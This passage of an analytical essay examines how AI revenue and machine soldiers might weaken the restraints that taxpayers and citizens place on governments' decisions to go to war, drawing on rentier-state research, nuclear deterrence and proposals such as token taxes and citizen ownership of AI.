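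Governments could not make up for this by raising taxes on wages. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

maximum revenue = *s* / (1 + *e · s*)

Here *s* is workers' share of national income and *e* measures how strongly people cut back on taxable work when taxes rise. If *e* is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of GDP when workers get 60 percent of income, 26 percent when they get 30 percent, and less than 10 percent when they get 10 percent. OECD governments collected taxes worth 34 percent of GDP on average in 2024, so they would need another source of money well before wages disappeared.

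### Three ways the change could affect war

A government could gain freedom from taxpayers without gaining freedom from soldiers, or the reverse. The table separates the cases.

| What AI supplies | Best-supported link | Largest extrapolation | Likely effect on war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | Windfalls help rulers with few supporters stay in office | AI income would affect leaders as oil income does | Small in established democracies, larger under leaders whom nobody can restrain |
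| Force only | Drones make leaders readier to start an operation | Machines could also hold ground and control crowds | More small wars against weak opponents |
| Both | No state has yet been in this position | Losing both restraints matters more than losing either one | Possibly wars of conquest that most citizens oppose |

A government that drew its revenue from AI but still relied on human soldiers would resemble an oil state. Colgan found no clear increase in disputes among oil states without revolutionary governments, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that extra revenue did not protect leaders who depended on large coalitions. If AI income worked the same way, it would pose less danger in the United States than in a country where a few people choose the leader. The money could also make a government less dependent on its citizens' willingness to fight, since it could pay people to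 volunteer, as Russia has done. An AI state might also lack some of the oil states' reasons for caution, such as their need for open sea lanes.

A government with machine soldiers and ordinary taxpayers would still have to ask people for money. Flores-Macías and Kreps's experiments suggest that war taxes reduce support, while Caverley expects the average voter to accept a war that richer people mostly pay for. Lin-Greenberg's experiments, which concerned aircraft in a crisis, suggest that such a government would start more operations but escalate less when it lost a machine. They are weak evidence about a robot army that occupies a country, and the war in Ukraine has not yet shown that machines can replace infantry.

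The United Arab Emirates may come closest to a government that doesn't depend on its citizens for taxes or soldiers. It collects little tax from them, and in 2015 it sent hundreds of hired Latin American fighters, most of them Colombian, to the war in Yemen. But it also sent its own soldiers, and one missile attack that September killed dozens of them. It withdrew most of its forces in 2019, when tension with Iran was rising and its cities and ports were within range of Iranian missiles.

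Restraints that look unimportant one at a time could matter a great deal together. Suppose a leader expects to gain 6 from a war but lose 5 from taxpayers' anger, 5 from opposition by soldiers and their families, and 2 from physical damage. The losses total 12, so the leader stays at peace. If AI removes either the taxpayers' or the soldiers' opposition, the losses are still 7, and the leader stays at peace. If it removes both, the losses fall to 2 and the leader attacks. One restraint could therefore disappear without changing a country's foreign policy, and observers could wrongly conclude that it had never mattered.

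The example assumes that the leader wants something from the war. Saudi Arabia had plenty of money and little need for taxpayers, yet it stayed fairly cautious for decades. A ruler with profitable data centers and an obedient army might also prefer enjoying them to going to war. But such a ruler would have less to fear at home from losing a war, and could profit more from conquest if machines in the captured territory did the work. Both arguments rest on models and historical analogies, since nobody has observed such a state.

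### Whether self-sufficient states would fight more

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which automation also weakens the ties between countries. Robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, and cheap solar power reduces the need for imported fuel. Countries trade less and come to see one another as expendable. They prepare for war, which frightens their neighbors into doing the same. Leaders then program fleets of drones to attack if an enemy crosses certain lines, and a small clash sets off a chain of automatic responses that ends in a world war.

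Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possible scenario and do not estimate how likely it is. Trade gives countries something to lose from war, but it did not prevent the First World War, whose main participants had traded heavily with each other. Dependence on imports can also be a reason to fight, as it was for Germany and Japan in the 1930s. A country that could make everything it needed would have less to lose from war with its trading partners and less reason to seize their resources.

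Self-sufficiency is also far off for any country that needs imported chips. During the transition, competition for chip factories might be more dangerous than the loss of trade. A country about to become self-sufficient might look to its rivals like a rising power, and under Fearon's theory, a declining rival may prefer to fight before the balance shifts.

### Nuclear weapons and what rulers still have to lose

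In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a country with nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half the population of South Korea and 7 percent of the population of the United States. Before nuclear weapons, such a country without an ally to protect it would have been helpless against a determined great power. North Korea's ability to destroy cities now makes an invasion too dangerous, however many drones the invader has.

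To escape this danger, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment, and get thousands of steps right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country to get around missile defenses.

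In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that feared a rival's AI would soon make its own nuclear weapons useless might attack while it still could, even if the fear was mistaken.

Nuclear deterrence might also weaken if rulers do not need their people. Fearon describes the threat as the destruction of major cities. A ruler who needs a city's workers, taxpayers and voters has strong reasons to avoid losing it, but one who needs only a few data centers and power plants might care less. A rival could restore much of the deterrent by targeting those facilities or the ruler's own shelters instead. This would do little to protect the people in the cities, whose safety would depend on whether their ruler valued something near them.

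The ruling group could also lose a great deal in a non-nuclear war. A country that earned most of its income from a few sites would be easier to cripple than one whose income came from millions of workers. This might make leaders cautious about enemies with long-range missiles, but it would do little to protect a poor country without them. Fearon expects AI to help strong states take territory from opponents without nuclear weapons, although he guesses that better targeting will usually help defenders more than attackers, who have to cross open ground.

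### Which remedies would make governments need people again

Requiring a legislature to approve any use of force would help only if the leader needed something from the legislators, as Trump needed money for the war in Iran. Legislators could keep this leverage by requiring all of the government's AI income to go into the ordinary budget, so that spending it would need their approval. This would give voters' representatives a say but would not make voters bear any more of the cost, and a legislature whose voters paid nothing for wars might approve them easily.

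Erskine and Miller describe two ways AI could enter the decision to go to war. Automated defenses could start a war by responding to a cyberattack or a clash between drones, and leaders could rely on AI predictions of what an enemy will do. Requiring a person to approve the first use of force would prevent automated defenses from starting a war by accident. It would help less when leaders rely on AI predictions, because people tend to trust computer output, a habit known as automation bias.

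A rule that a person must approve any war would not make the government need the public, since that person might be the ruler who wanted the war. A rule that let one officer approve 10,000 attacks with a single order would also restore almost none of that need. Requiring a different person to approve each attack would do more, because if an army needed 10,000 operators to use its drones, many of them could refuse and their families could object. Armies would resist this requirement, because a rival with faster machines might defeat them.

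Citizens could also own a share of the machines. Korinek and Lockwood discuss sovereign wealth funds, through which governments own investments, and "universal basic capital," which would give people shares in AI companies. The two might have similar effects on poverty but opposite effects on how much the government depends on its citizens. A fund that paid its profits to the government would make the government a rentier, unless a strong parliament controlled the money. If the profits went to citizens first, the government would have to tax citizens to pay for a war.

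Martin's experiments in Uganda suggest that people are more willing to punish leaders for wasting money they once held themselves. Alaska, for example, pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half. The cut became a major issue in the 2018 election, and Walker dropped out of the race shortly before the vote. Alaskans reacted as people often do to a tax increase, although most had done nothing to produce the oil.

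But shareholders cannot strike as workers can. If every citizen stopped cooperating, the data centers would keep running, and a government with its own machine police could confiscate the shares. Ownership could give people stronger reasons to resist a war, but it would not by itself give them the means, so it would work best alongside courts, elections and armed forces that the ruler could not override.

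### Whether a token tax would create a new kind of rent

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI by the token, the small piece of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for their services. With a 10 percent tax, a company that charged a user $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final users' purchases, so a business that used AI to make something else would be exempt. Cloud companies would check how many tokens each AI company sold. If they could not verify the number, the government would charge a standard amount for that kind of model, a method borrowed from Norway.

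Irwin and colleagues themselves warn that governments living on taxes on AI instead of workers could become rentier states, and they want token taxes in place before governments lose the incentive to look after people. Whether the tax would avoid that problem depends on who ends up paying it. If companies raised their prices to cover it, it would work like a sales tax on AI, and the government would still need residents with money to spend.

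Korinek and Lockwood also treat token taxes on final users as consumption taxes. They show that a constant tax on all consumption has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. For example, a 25 percent consumption tax is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on both, because someone who pays $125 for $100 of goods gives a fifth of the money to the government. While people live on wages and savings, such a tax keeps the government dependent on them much as an income tax does.

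That would change if people lived on government payments. Suppose the state gave someone $110, which they spent on $100 of AI services and $10 of token tax. The state would get back $10 and would have to raise the other $100 elsewhere, probably from the owners of AI. Taxpayers who are passing the government's money back to it have little power to withhold it.

People might also fail to notice the tax. In Weigel's experiment in Congo, a collector came to the door, while a token tax would be included in a monthly bill. Governments could require companies to list it separately, but shoppers rarely think about the sales taxes that many governments already collect.

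The token tax would do more for countries without large AI companies, because they could collect it wherever people used the AI. The money would come from their own residents, so it would be less like a rent than a share of a foreign company's profits would be. These countries might still need the approval of the countries that supply the AI. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services, and Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries adopt the token tax together so they are harder to pressure.

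AI would resemble oil much more closely if AI systems eventually used most of the economy's output themselves. Taxes on what people buy would then raise little, so Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing the machines' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at around 4 percent a year. A government that taxed a vast stock of machines at that rate would have a reliable income that almost no citizen had helped to produce.
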